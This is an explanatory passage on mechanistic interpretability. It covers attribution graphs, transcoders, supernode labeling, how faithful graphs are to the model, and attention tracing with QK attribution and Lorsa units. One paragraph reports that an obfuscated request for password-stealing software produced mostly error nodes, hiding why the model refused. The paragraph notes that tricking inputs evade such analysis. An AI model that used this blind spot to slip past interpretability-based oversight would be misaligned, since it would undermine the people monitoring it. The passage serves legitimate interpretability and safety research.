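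Deciding which features to group into a supernode takes judgment. The researchers sometimes grouped features that are active in similar contexts and sometimes features with similar edges, depending on the claim they wanted to test. They wanted the features in a supernode to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. In a graph about the basketball player Michael Jordan, one supernode includes a feature that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan", because its response to the name was the relevant part on that prompt.

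### Connections across prompts

Lindsey and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces". Each graph records a single run, so a general account of the model would need global weights, which describe how features are connected regardless of the prompt.

The fixed connections between transcoder features, which the previous section described, are a simple version. Their main flaw is interference, the strong chance connections between features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each weight V by a measure of how active the source i is when the target j is active:

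V × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j],

where E is the average over a large body of text. Suppose feature j is active on 100 tokens with activation 1, and feature i is active on 25 of the same tokens with activation 2. The factor is 0.5, so a weight of 3 becomes 1.5. If the two are never active together, the result is zero.

For a feature that promotes the names of games, this correction removed many unrelated connections from the top of the list. But it can make a tiny weight look important if the two features are often active together. It also misses suppression, because a feature that reliably switches another off will rarely be active at the same time as the other. The formula covers only connections within one token position, so it leaves out all the information that attention moves between positions.

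Ameisen and colleagues found the model's global weights difficult to understand as a whole, but the weights connecting features active on two-digit addition were mostly interpretable. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed features that promote numbers ending in 5.

### Labeling the graph

The calculations above run automatically, but someone still has to name the features and group them into supernodes. Features are easiest to name in early layers, where they respond to particular words, and in late layers, where they promote particular words. Features in between are more abstract. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but found human ones more reliable. They also tried to form supernodes automatically by clustering features with similar decoder vectors or similar edges, but no method covered all the groupings they needed.

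Annotating one graph takes an estimated one to two hours. People had already generated over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia when Lindsey and colleagues wrote their 2025 report, so probably no one has read most of them carefully. Several groups have since tried to automate annotation.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) test each feature on other prompts. A language model writes four or five short probes with the same structure as the original prompt, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Fixed rules then classify each feature by where its activation peaks. A feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes is named after that word. A feature that peaks on words like "is" and "the", and sits in layer 7 or later, is named for a nearby content word, as in "say Austin". On the original Dallas prompt, one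 feature looked like a detector for the word "is". Across the probes it peaked on "is", "as" and "the", always just before "capital", so the rules named it "say capital".

For the Dallas graph in Gemma 2 2B, the rules placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight supernodes, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A human annotation on Neuronpedia has 21 features in five supernodes, with a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. The automatic version scores higher simply because it includes more features. Neither score depends on how the features are grouped or named.

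Birardi and Paulo tested the labels more directly by swapping one state for another. They suppressed the features labeled for, say, Indiana and amplified those for Texas, then checked whether the model answered "Austin". This worked for 40 of the 49 other states with the automatic Texas supernodes and for 38 with the human-labeled ones. Steering random features never worked, and steering the most influential features regardless of label worked for 6 states at most. The human labels covered only Texas, since nobody had annotated the other 49 graphs.

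Across all pairs of states, swaps based on the automatic labels redirected the answer in 72.8% of cases. The rate was 77.8% for book characters and their authors, 41.7% for products and company founders, and 18.9% for paintings and painters. A swap counted as a success if any of seven combinations of supernodes worked at any of the strengths tested. Random features, tested with the same search over strengths, reached 7.6% at most, so the labels carry information, but the rates show what a researcher can achieve after some searching. The labeling rules also rely on a list of English function words, which did not carry over well to French.

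Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use GPT-5 mini instead of probes to describe and group features. It writes a description of each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the descriptions of the 50 most influential features into supernodes, assigns the remaining features in batches, and merges or drops groups. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features.

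Patel and colleagues used 15 graphs that people had annotated. They asked a language model to pick, from ten feature descriptions, the one that belonged to a given supernode. It was right 66.6% of the time for the human supernodes and 80.8% for the automatic ones, when the pipeline was given only the top 50 features. The test is partly circular, because the pipeline had grouped features using the same kind of descriptions. When the language model instead had to identify texts that activate the supernode's features, it scored 81.8% for the human supernodes and 81.7% for the automatic ones.

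The pipeline also found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one. These are easy cases, with a single well-known step to find. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier studies had found. The pipeline ignores each feature's layer and position and all the edges of the graph, which a human annotator would use.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the edges and their effects to group neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each neuron, the researchers calculate how much each prompt token contributed to its activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. They group neurons that are similar in both respects. To combine the two similarities, they use a harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low, so similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18 instead of the 0.5 an ordinary average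 would give. This separates neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions. The researchers have to choose the number of groups, and they used 64 for the capital-city questions.

When Arora and colleagues zeroed a group that their system had labeled "capital city first token", the model's answer to the Dallas question changed from "Austin" to "Texas". They also compared the system's descriptions of eight supernodes with a human expert's. Another model used each description to predict which prompt tokens drive the supernode and which outputs it affects. For the prompt tokens, its predictions correlated with the true values about equally well (0.77 with the system's descriptions, 0.78 with the expert's). For the outputs, the system's descriptions did better (0.81 against 0.65), but the system made 20 attempts at each description and kept the best.

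In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues use AI agents in place of a finished diagram. The agents follow the edges of a graph to answer a question in plain language, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features. On three test tasks, they matched or outperformed specialized methods that don't use the graph.

When annotation takes little effort, researchers can also look for interesting graphs without a hypothesis. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia text, had a language model select 10 for them to read, and found two of those interesting. In one, Gemma 2 2B continued "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Many of the active features related to rivers, although the text had not mentioned water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River".

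## How far can an attribution graph be trusted?

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model exactly, but it describes the original model only if the two work in the same way. Identical outputs on one prompt are no evidence that they do, because the error terms force the match. Ameisen and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" for the degree to which the two models respond alike to an intervention. They point out that a transcoder could reproduce every MLP output in its training text and still have learned a different function, and the difference would show only on unfamiliar inputs.

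Researchers judge an attribution graph either by calculating scores from the graph or by intervening on the original model and comparing the result with what the graph implies.

### What the scores measure

The toy graph for "Dallas" had a replacement score of 0.59 and a completeness score of 0.81. Replacement counts only influence that traces back to a token, while completeness also gives partial credit to some influence that traces back to an error node. The completeness score also depends on which nodes are counted. The 0.81 covers only nodes that have inputs. Including tokens and error nodes would raise it to 0.87, because they have no inputs and therefore none from errors.

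Ameisen and colleagues published both scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which their 18-layer model completes with "telephone". They drew one graph with cross-layer transcoders and one with per-layer transcoders, each with 10 million features in total. They also compared path lengths on the Copenhagen prompt.

| | Completeness ("telephone") | Replacement ("telephone") | Average path length (Copenhagen) |
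|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

Path length is the average number of steps from a token to the output, weighted by path strength. In the toy graph, "Dallas" reaches "Austin" through two-step paths with a total strength of 0.23 and a three-step path with a strength of 0.36, so the average is (2 × 0.23 + 3 × 0.36) / 0.59 = 2.6.

The difference in path length can account for most of the gap in replacement scores. If 80% of the input at each step in the cross-layer graph comes from readable nodes, about 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 of the influence gets through 2.3 steps without meeting an error. For the per-layer graph, with 78% and 3.7 steps, the estimate is 0.78^3.7 = 0.40. Both are close to the measured scores, although the lengths and the scores come from different prompts. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also suggest, in their survey *Feature Superposition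 in Neural Networks*, that shorter paths have fewer chances to meet an error node. If so, the cross-layer transcoder's advantage comes mostly from its shorter paths, since it explains each step only slightly better.

Neither score measures how much of the model researchers understand. The cross-layer transcoder in this comparison has a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, yet 39% of the influence in the "telephone" graph comes from errors. A small part of an activation can also matter more than a large one. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Wes Gurnee and others split a concept's representation into two parts, the smaller of which held 6 to 7% of the variance. When they replaced the smaller part with the corresponding part from a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the larger part had this effect in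 5% of trials.

Most readers see simplified diagrams of supernodes, which usually come without a score. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score theirs because the diagrams leave out uninteresting but necessary features, such as one for "this is a math problem". The human-annotated Dallas diagram that Birardi and Paulo examined had a replacement score of only 0.30.

### Why a shorter path can be less faithful

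Cross-layer transcoders shorten paths mainly by merging features that repeat the same information from layer to layer, as they did with the seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. Merging makes the graph easier to read and also helps with tracing, because if per-layer transcoders miss one link in such a chain, the researcher can't follow the path any further back.

But merging also changes how the parts of the model are connected. Suppose layer 1 recognizes "Copenhagen" and writes a signal, and layer 2 reads that signal and writes "Denmark". A faithful transcoder needs one feature in each layer. A cross-layer transcoder needs only one layer 1 feature, which contributes "Copenhagen" to the first MLP's output and "Denmark" to the second's. Both solutions reconstruct the MLP outputs perfectly, but the training penalty is about λ per active feature, or 2λ for the faithful solution and λ for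 the shortcut, so training favors the shortcut.

The two solutions behave differently only under an intervention. If a researcher deletes the "Copenhagen" signal before layer 2 reads it, the original model stops writing "Denmark". The cross-layer replacement still writes it because its "Denmark" signal comes straight from the layer 1 feature.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) cites a critique on the forum LessWrong that makes this objection in its title, "Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits". The example above shows that the incentive exists, but experiments are needed to measure how much it distorts the graphs of real models.

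### Testing a graph on the original model

To test a graph, researchers change a feature's activation in the original model and measure the effect on later features and the answer. This is awkward with cross-layer features because each one writes to many layers. Suppose a feature contributes 2 units to the output of layer 2 and 2 units to the output of layer 3. In the original model, layer 3 may write its 2 units in response to what layer 2 wrote. If so, adding 2 units at layer 2 and letting the model run already produces the 2 units at layer 3, and adding another 2 units there would count the same effect twice.

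Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a method they call constrained patching. They record the MLP outputs on the unchanged prompt and choose a range of layers, ending at what they call the intervention layer. Within the range, they replace each MLP output with

y(ℓ) + (M − 1) · a · d(ℓ),

where y(ℓ) is the recorded output, a is the feature's activation, d(ℓ) is its decoder vector for layer ℓ, and M is the factor by which they multiply the activation. With M = 0 the feature is off, and with M = −1 its sign is reversed. After the intervention layer, the MLPs run normally, but the attention weights stay at their recorded values.

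Because the outputs inside the range are fixed in advance, the change can't set off further changes there. Iterative patching instead recalculates the features inside the range, which lets knock-on effects through, but errors can build up with the repeated encoding and decoding. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking graphs. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), who introduced the *circuit-tracer* library, explain that it offers both methods and uses iterative patching by default. An intervention run with its default settings is therefore a somewhat different test from the ones Anthropic published for Claude.

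Constrained patching guarantees some of its own results, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper that applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C raises the probability of the answer. If B reads from a layer inside the patched range, reducing A is certain to reduce B, because calculating the edge and running the experiment both multiply the same decoder and encoder vectors. The real test is whether C and the answer also change. If they don't, the graph may be missing a stronger mechanism, or the original model may have no such chain. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to the effect on the answer.

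Some of these tests are quite demanding. In the graph for 36 + 59, Haiku works out the last digit of the sum and its approximate size along separate paths. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed correct, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had added the 9 in 59 to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

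### How accurate the predictions are

Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether graphs predict the effects of interventions in general. On 20 prompts, they removed every feature in turn and measured how much each later feature changed. The Spearman correlation between the influence calculated from the graph and the measured change was 0.72, where 1 means the two rank in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Influence was also a better predictor of how much removing a feature would change the model's output than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output.

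The 0.72 probably overstates how well the graphs predict indirect effects. The patched range covered the feature's own layer and the next two, so the method guaranteed agreement on direct effects within those layers. The researchers also compared only the sizes of the effects, because influence has no sign. A feature that strengthened another when it should have weakened it would still count as agreement.

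A second experiment compared the local replacement model as a whole with the original. The researchers made the same change at one token position in both models and compared how activations shifted in later layers. The change was either a random direction, the encoder vector of a feature, or a change to an earlier feature. One layer later, the shifts in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, or between 0.6 and 0.8 in the more detailed results. At a similarity of 0.8, the direction predicted by the replacement model accounts for 0.8² = 64% of the squared size of the real shift. The remaining 36% is consistent with the reported error of about 0.4.

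The agreement got much worse over the following layers. The direction of the change drifted gradually, but its size could be far off. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the local replacement model keeps the rescaling factors fixed, whereas the original model adjusts them when activations grow. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, even though they reconstruct the MLP outputs better.

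Per-layer transcoders predicted the direction of effects about as well as cross-layer transcoders. They predicted the size more accurately one layer after the change, but the errors of the largest per-layer transcoders grew somewhat faster over several layers. Any harm from the shortcuts in cross-layer transcoders did not produce a clear disadvantage here. Neither design predicted effects reliably across many layers, and a typical chain of reasoning in a graph spans many layers.

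### Why the case studies look better than the averages

In the published case studies, interventions mostly had the expected effects, which seems at odds with these measurements. This is partly because the case studies are an easier test. The researchers usually change a whole supernode at once and check whether the effects go in the right direction. They often have to push features to a negative multiple of their normal activation because setting them to zero is not enough to change the answer. They also try several intervention layers and use the one with the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues themselves describe this validation as "very coarse". It can show that a mechanism exists, but it tends to overestimate how much of the behavior the mechanism explains.

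Two precautions make the results more convincing. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues chose their labels and supernodes before they measured the effects of the interventions, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. In their experiment with state capitals, Birardi and Paulo let the attention weights change, which removes one source of guaranteed agreement, and the labeled features still worked far more often than random ones. They checked only the final answer, though, so the experiment provides little evidence about the edges between the features.

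### What a graph leaves out

An attribution graph does not explain why the model attends where it does, and this gap is large enough to need separate treatment. The graph can also leave out steps that happen in the MLPs.

The most visible gaps are the error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software, writing the request with scrambled letters and erratic capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find out what had activated the refusal features. The transcoder had seen little text of this kind in training. This is a serious problem for safety work, since attempts to trick a model often look unusual. In their five-group study of open-weight models, Lindsey and colleagues also often found too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

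Larger transcoders reduce the errors, but probably not to zero. Shi and colleagues report a formula that Engels and others fitted to sparse autoencoders for one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. With n features, the unexplained share of the variance was

0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317).

The formula gives 31% for 16,384 features and 22% for about a million, and it levels off near 19%. That limit is an extrapolation, and it applies to sparse autoencoders, not transcoders. The same study found that large autoencoders performed poorly on mostly the same contexts as small ones, which also suggests that size alone won't fix the problem.

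Inactive features are harder to notice because they don't appear in the graph. In Haiku, features for familiar names switch off "can't answer" features. Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +4 from features that are active on any question and −6 from a "Michael Jordan" feature. Its pre-activation is −2, so it is inactive and has no node, although the model only answers because this feature is off. A researcher who already suspects a particular inactive feature can add it to the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found the ones they added by comparing pairs of prompts about known and unknown names, such as Michael Jordan and an invented "Michael Batkin", and looking at features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. This requires knowing which comparison to make, whereas one of the main attractions of attribution graphs is that they don't require a hypothesis in advance.

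### Features that are too narrow

Transcoders also tend to split general concepts into narrow ones. The missing feature for "say 'during'" was an example. Splitting would be harmless if the model itself used these narrow concepts, but the training objective can produce them anyway. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and others with artificial data that came from just two clusters. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features achieved a lower training loss than the best possible dictionary of two. (A dictionary is the set of features that a sparse autoencoder or transcoder learns.)

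A related problem, absorption, can be derived using two concepts, "US city" and "New York", where the second never appears without the first. Suppose their directions w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular and of length 1, and "US city" appears alone in a share p of inputs and together with "New York" in a share q. A dictionary with one feature per concept activates both features on New York inputs, each with activation 1, so the average total activation is p + 2q.

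Now let the "New York" feature write w₂ + δw₁, taking over a fraction δ of the work of the "US city" feature, whose activation on New York drops to 1 − δ. The reconstruction is still perfect, since (1 − δ)w₁ + w₂ + δw₁ = w₁ + w₂. But the average total activation is now

p + (2 − δ)q,

which falls as δ rises. At δ = 1, the "US city" feature is silent on New York and has become a feature for "US cities except New York". Chanin and others derived this for sparse autoencoders that pay a price for total activation. A penalty on the number of active features has the same effect, because at δ = 1 New York activates one feature instead of two.

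A graph for a prompt about New York would lack the "US city" node, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the model did not use the category. Researchers partly make up for feature splitting by grouping features into supernodes, but this can't restore a feature that is inactive on the prompt. Grouping also makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism, because different members of a group may be active on each.

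One possible remedy for absorption is a Matryoshka dictionary, which has nested sets of features. The smallest set must reconstruct the activations on its own, so its features have to stay general. Shi and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 200 sparse autoencoders in which widening the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 features made absorption worse for every design except Matryoshka. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues listed the same idea for transcoders among their open questions.

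### One prompt at a time

Even an accurate graph covers only one prompt, so it can't show how often the model uses a mechanism. When a mechanism is missing from a graph, it's also unclear why. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku had features for a planned rhyme word in about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

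"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though it says this is difficult to quantify. The published examples all come from the successful cases, and the paper describes them as existence proofs, meaning that each shows a mechanism operating in a particular context. They are therefore much better evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans its rhymes than of how often it does so. The researchers also judged success themselves, so a group with a smaller model, different transcoders or a stricter standard could get a quite different fraction.

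### Independent tests of the features

Other groups have tested whether readable features correspond to anything in the model. Most of this work is on sparse autoencoders, but it is relevant to transcoders because researchers train both with similar objectives and label their features the same way.

In a 2026 experiment that Shi and colleagues review, Korznikov and others trained sparse autoencoders with the decoder vectors or encoder weights frozen at random values, or with decoder vectors that could move only slightly from their random starting values. The features scored 0.87 on an automated readability test, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On one causal editing benchmark, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. A good readability score is therefore weak evidence that training has found the directions the model uses.

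The same study tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known directions. Two common designs explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three of the directions, while a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them in the same setting. A separate study on GPT-2 small used a harder causal test. Makelov and others edited a few features to change which name the model gave in sentences like the one about Mary and John, and autoencoders with random decoders did markedly worse than trained ones.

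The most favorable evidence for transcoders comes from the small transformer with specialized neurons in *Sparse Transformer*, where the transcoder's features matched the neurons better than a sparse autoencoder's did. The transcoder still did better when the researchers changed the number of active features and tried two other activation schemes, with three random starts each. But this transformer was designed to have specialized neurons, and most neurons in real models are not specialized.

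For larger models, researchers can compare derivatives. Suppose that two concepts, A and B, always occur together in the training text, and that an MLP responds to A while its transcoder has learned to respond to B. Their outputs agree on all of the training text, but they come apart as soon as B appears without A. Derivatives reveal the difference without any such text. A small change to A in the input changes the MLP's output but not the transcoder's. The matrix of all these derivatives is the Jacobian, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a proposed remedy called Jacobian matching, in which training also penalizes the difference between the two matrices:

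loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + μ ‖J − Ĵ‖² + sparsity penalty.

Here J is the Jacobian of the MLP, Ĵ is that of the transcoder, and μ sets the weight of the new term.

The October 2026 study *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured how closely the Jacobians of six Google DeepMind transcoders match those of the MLPs they replace, in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. In the late layers, the transcoders' cosine similarity was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than that of a simple alternative that keeps only a few of the MLP's own neurons. Transcoder features that closely resembled single neurons accounted for nearly all of the agreement. The other features on their own reached a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, except in the last few layers.

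## Can the graphs explain where a model attends?

An attribution graph holds attention fixed, so it can't explain why a head attended where it did. This limitation matters little on some prompts, but on others most of the computation is determining where to attend. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes two such prompts.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong direct edge to the answer from the "Sally" features on the token where the name first appears. So the model answered "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally". This explains very little, since an induction circuit would produce the same edge, and so would a head that simply copied the last name in the text.

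The other prompt asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B", and the graph has an edge to this answer from the letter B in the list of options. A model that always chose the second option could have the same edge. The graph doesn't show how Haiku recognized 1945 as the right year.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

A head sets its attention weights in two steps. It gives each position a score, which is the dot product of a query vector from the current position and a key vector from the position it might attend to. Softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If x_q and x_k are the residual stream at the two positions, then

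score = (W_Q x_q) · (W_K x_k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K.

The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in x_q when x_k is fixed, and the other way round. If each vector is a sum of parts, the score is therefore a sum over all pairs of parts. Kamath and colleagues use this in a method they call QK attribution. They train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer to break both vectors into features. Suppose feature i has activation a_i at the query position, feature j has activation b_j at the key position, and v_i and v_j are their decoder vectors. Then

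score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms for the bias and the reconstruction error.

For an example, change the aunt's name to "Mary Sue" and end the prompt on the second "Mary". Haiku answers "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found that "Mary" features on the query side interacted with "token after Mary" features on the key side. Separately, "name of an aunt or uncle" features on one side interacted with the same kind of feature on the other. With invented numbers, the contributions to the score for attending from "Mary" to "Sue" might be:

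| Query feature (on "Mary") | Key feature "token after Mary", activation 3 | Key feature "name of an aunt or uncle", activation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary", activation 2 | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 2 × 2 × 0 = 0 |
| "name of an aunt or uncle", activation 1 | 1 × 3 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1 |

The score is 4. The zeros are consistent with Kamath and colleagues' results, which also showed no strong contributions from the mixed pairs. If the heads had a single query pattern and a single key pattern, every entry would be a row number times a column number, so a table with 3 and 1 on the diagonal could not have zeros elsewhere. The heads must be using at least two separate criteria.

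A token's attention weight depends on the scores at other positions as well as its own. If "Sue" scores 4 and two other positions each score 2, "Sue" gets e⁴ / (e⁴ + 2e²) = 79% of the attention. Without the "Mary" pair, its score would be 1 and its share 16%. If "Sue" still scored 4 but a fourth position scored 6, the share for "Sue" would fall to 12%. To explain why a head attended to one token, a researcher may therefore need to know why the other tokens scored low. QK attribution can be run on those positions too, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to pick out the important ones.

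Position also complicates the explanation because many models use rotary position embeddings, which change the query and key matrices depending on where a token is. Part of the attention score therefore comes from information that is not in the residual stream. In a story with several aunts, the model should probably prefer the one mentioned last, but the researchers left that question open.

Two other studies split scores without tracing a particular prompt or without learned features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calculates the score of every pair of features directly from a head's weights, then looks for features that attend to only a few others or attract a lot of attention. With 16,384 features, that makes about 268 million pairs per head. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) instead splits W_QK itself into a sum of simple terms:

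score = Σ_k σ_k (u_k · x_q)(w_k · x_k),

where u_k and w_k are the matrix's singular vectors and σ_k is the strength of each term. In open-weight Pythia models, a few terms made up most of the score for heads in the Mary-and-John circuit, and the split generally became sparser during training. This approach needs no sparse autoencoder, but someone still has to work out what each direction represents.

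### Finding the heads behind an edge

QK attribution explains one head at a time, so the researcher first has to know which heads carried an edge. Those heads are hard to identify in a transcoder graph. If each layer has 16 heads, information can cross it through any of them or stay in the residual stream, which makes 17 options per layer. Over ten layers there are 17¹⁰, or about two trillion, routes, even without counting detours through other tokens.

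Kamath and colleagues therefore build their graphs from the residual-stream features at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. The contribution of head h to the edge from feature s to feature t, which they call the head loading, is

a_s × a_t × (v_tᵀ W_O W_V v_s) × A_h(t, s),

where A_h(t, s) is the head's attention weight between the two positions. The drawback is that edges through the MLPs are no longer linear, so they may hold only for that prompt. This gives up the main advantage of transcoders. The researchers also tried designs with separate features for the attention layers, but the errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

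### What QK attribution found in Claude

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads moved the name to the end of the prompt. They attended to names in general and, more specifically, to names of aunts and uncles. Earlier, at the first "Sally" token, other heads had copied the information that the previous word was "Aunt". They did this through an interaction between "first name" features on the query side and features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." on the key side. This is the induction circuit from the small models, but with more abstract criteria than an exact token match.

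To test this, the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where the heads calculate their attention scores, so the heads could still have copied the name if they had attended to it. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic aunt names instead.

On the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to the option that carried "correct answer" features. Part of the attention score came from the constant bias on the query side, so these heads seem to favor correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the text calls for a choice between options. The model's answer changed when the researchers weakened the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to A or C. They traced these features back to ones for 1945 and the end of the war, but error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens, so the graph only partly explains how Haiku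 knows that 1945 is right.

The method also confirmed an earlier guess about antonyms. When asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), Haiku answers "grand" (big). The first graphs showed edges from "small" features to "large" features but didn't explain the switch. Kamath and colleagues traced these edges to a limited set of attention heads. When they suppressed the "opposite" features on the query side, the model answered with near-synonyms of "petit", such as "faible" (weak). Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

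Asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku answers "Yes", and asked whether it is red, Haiku answers "No". The researchers found no clear evidence that it works out the color of a banana and compares that with the color in the question, as they had expected. In both graphs, features on "banana" fed the features behind the answer, and the small differences between these inputs did not explain why the answers differed.

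One group of attention heads, called concordance heads, carried the edge for yellow, and a different group, called discordance heads, carried it for red. Pairs of "banana" and "yellow" features raised the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while "banana" and "red" did the reverse. A graph with frozen attention can't show this, because the comparison happens in the attention scores.

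Strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature on the query side was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head could also flip the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" took a stronger intervention, possibly because several concordance heads each detect a different property and all of them must signal a match.

The same heads behaved the same way on "18+5=23", which Haiku accepts, and "18+6=23", which it rejects. Features for numbers five apart, active on "23", raised the concordance heads' scores for "5" and lowered them for "6". So the model may check the sum by recognizing a pattern rather than adding. The eigenvalues of W_QK provide evidence that does not depend on the learned features. They are mostly positive for the concordance heads, so similar vectors at the two positions tend to raise the score, and mostly negative for the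 discordance heads.

### Replacing attention layers with readable units

Standard circuit tracing still uses the model's own attention, as Barez and colleagues note in their November 2026 survey. Individual heads are hard to read for much the same reason as individual neurons. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, tested this on Anthropic's 18-layer research model with units that could each use a mixture of heads. When the team restricted each unit to one head, they needed two to four times as many active units for the same reconstruction error, and the units were harder to interpret. They had also tried to train a layer of many simple heads to imitate an attention layer. Some of the new heads were readable, but the team could not solve the training problems.

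The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University in China has since got a similar idea to work. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace an attention layer with a large number of small heads, of which only a few are active at a time. They call this Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa. Each unit i reads one number from every position and writes along one direction:

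z_i(t) = Σ over s of A_i(t,s) · (r_i · x(s))

output(t) = Σ over i of z_i(t) · d_i.

Here A_i holds the unit's attention weights, r_i is the direction it reads and d_i is the direction it writes. A Lorsa unit copies only one kind of information, so it is easier to name than an ordinary head, which can copy many kinds at once. The units included cleaner and more specific versions of several known heads, including induction heads and successor heads. Successor heads move from one item in a sequence to the next, as from Monday to Tuesday.

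Lorsa for the attention layers and transcoders for the MLPs together give every layer of a model a sparse replacement. He et al. first combined them on a two-layer transformer and obtained a clear graph of the induction circuit, but the model was too weak to show anything more interesting. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) applies the same combination to a version of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program. The OpenMOSS team calls the result a complete replacement model and introduced it for language models in February 2026, according to the page for its training library, *Llamascopium*.

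Anyone can now draw these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced the tool in April in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, with a new graph of the Dallas question. The graph adds a node for each active Lorsa unit to the usual feature nodes. Selecting a Lorsa node shows the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to the unit's attention score (Neuronpedia, *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*). It also shows the features that contributed most in total across all their pairs, which helps when a score comes from many weak pairs. Readers can use this to see why a unit attended to "Dallas", which the original graph could not show.

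The labels still need careful interpretation. For example, Neuronpedia labels one unit in layer 26 'say "Chinese locations"', which describes what the unit promotes but not when it attends or what it attends to.

The graphs are also larger. Neuronpedia lists about 16,000 Lorsa units per layer, with 64 active at each token. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, so a ten-token prompt can have almost 18,000 attention nodes before pruning, against roughly 1,000 feature nodes in a cross-layer graph. Training is also harder, because units that move information between tokens have to be trained on whole passages. OpenMOSS also found that attention outputs occupy relatively few dimensions, so many learned features end up dead unless they are initialized within those dimensions.

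Neuronpedia's launch page gives no completeness score for these graphs, but they probably explain a smaller share of the answer than ordinary graphs do, even though they cover more kinds of computation. In an ordinary graph, the attention layers add no errors because the heads are the original ones. Replacing the heads with sparse units adds an error wherever the units fail to reproduce what the heads do. In the earlier estimate for a cross-layer graph, 60% of the influence passed through without meeting an error. One extra attention step of the same quality would reduce that to 48%.

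### Behavior spread across many heads

To stop Haiku from repeating "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of its heads. They suspect this is because heads in later layers compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. A large head loading therefore shows what a head contributed on a prompt, but not that the model would fail without it. The researchers label heads only by what they do on the prompt being studied, and expect them to have other roles on other prompts.

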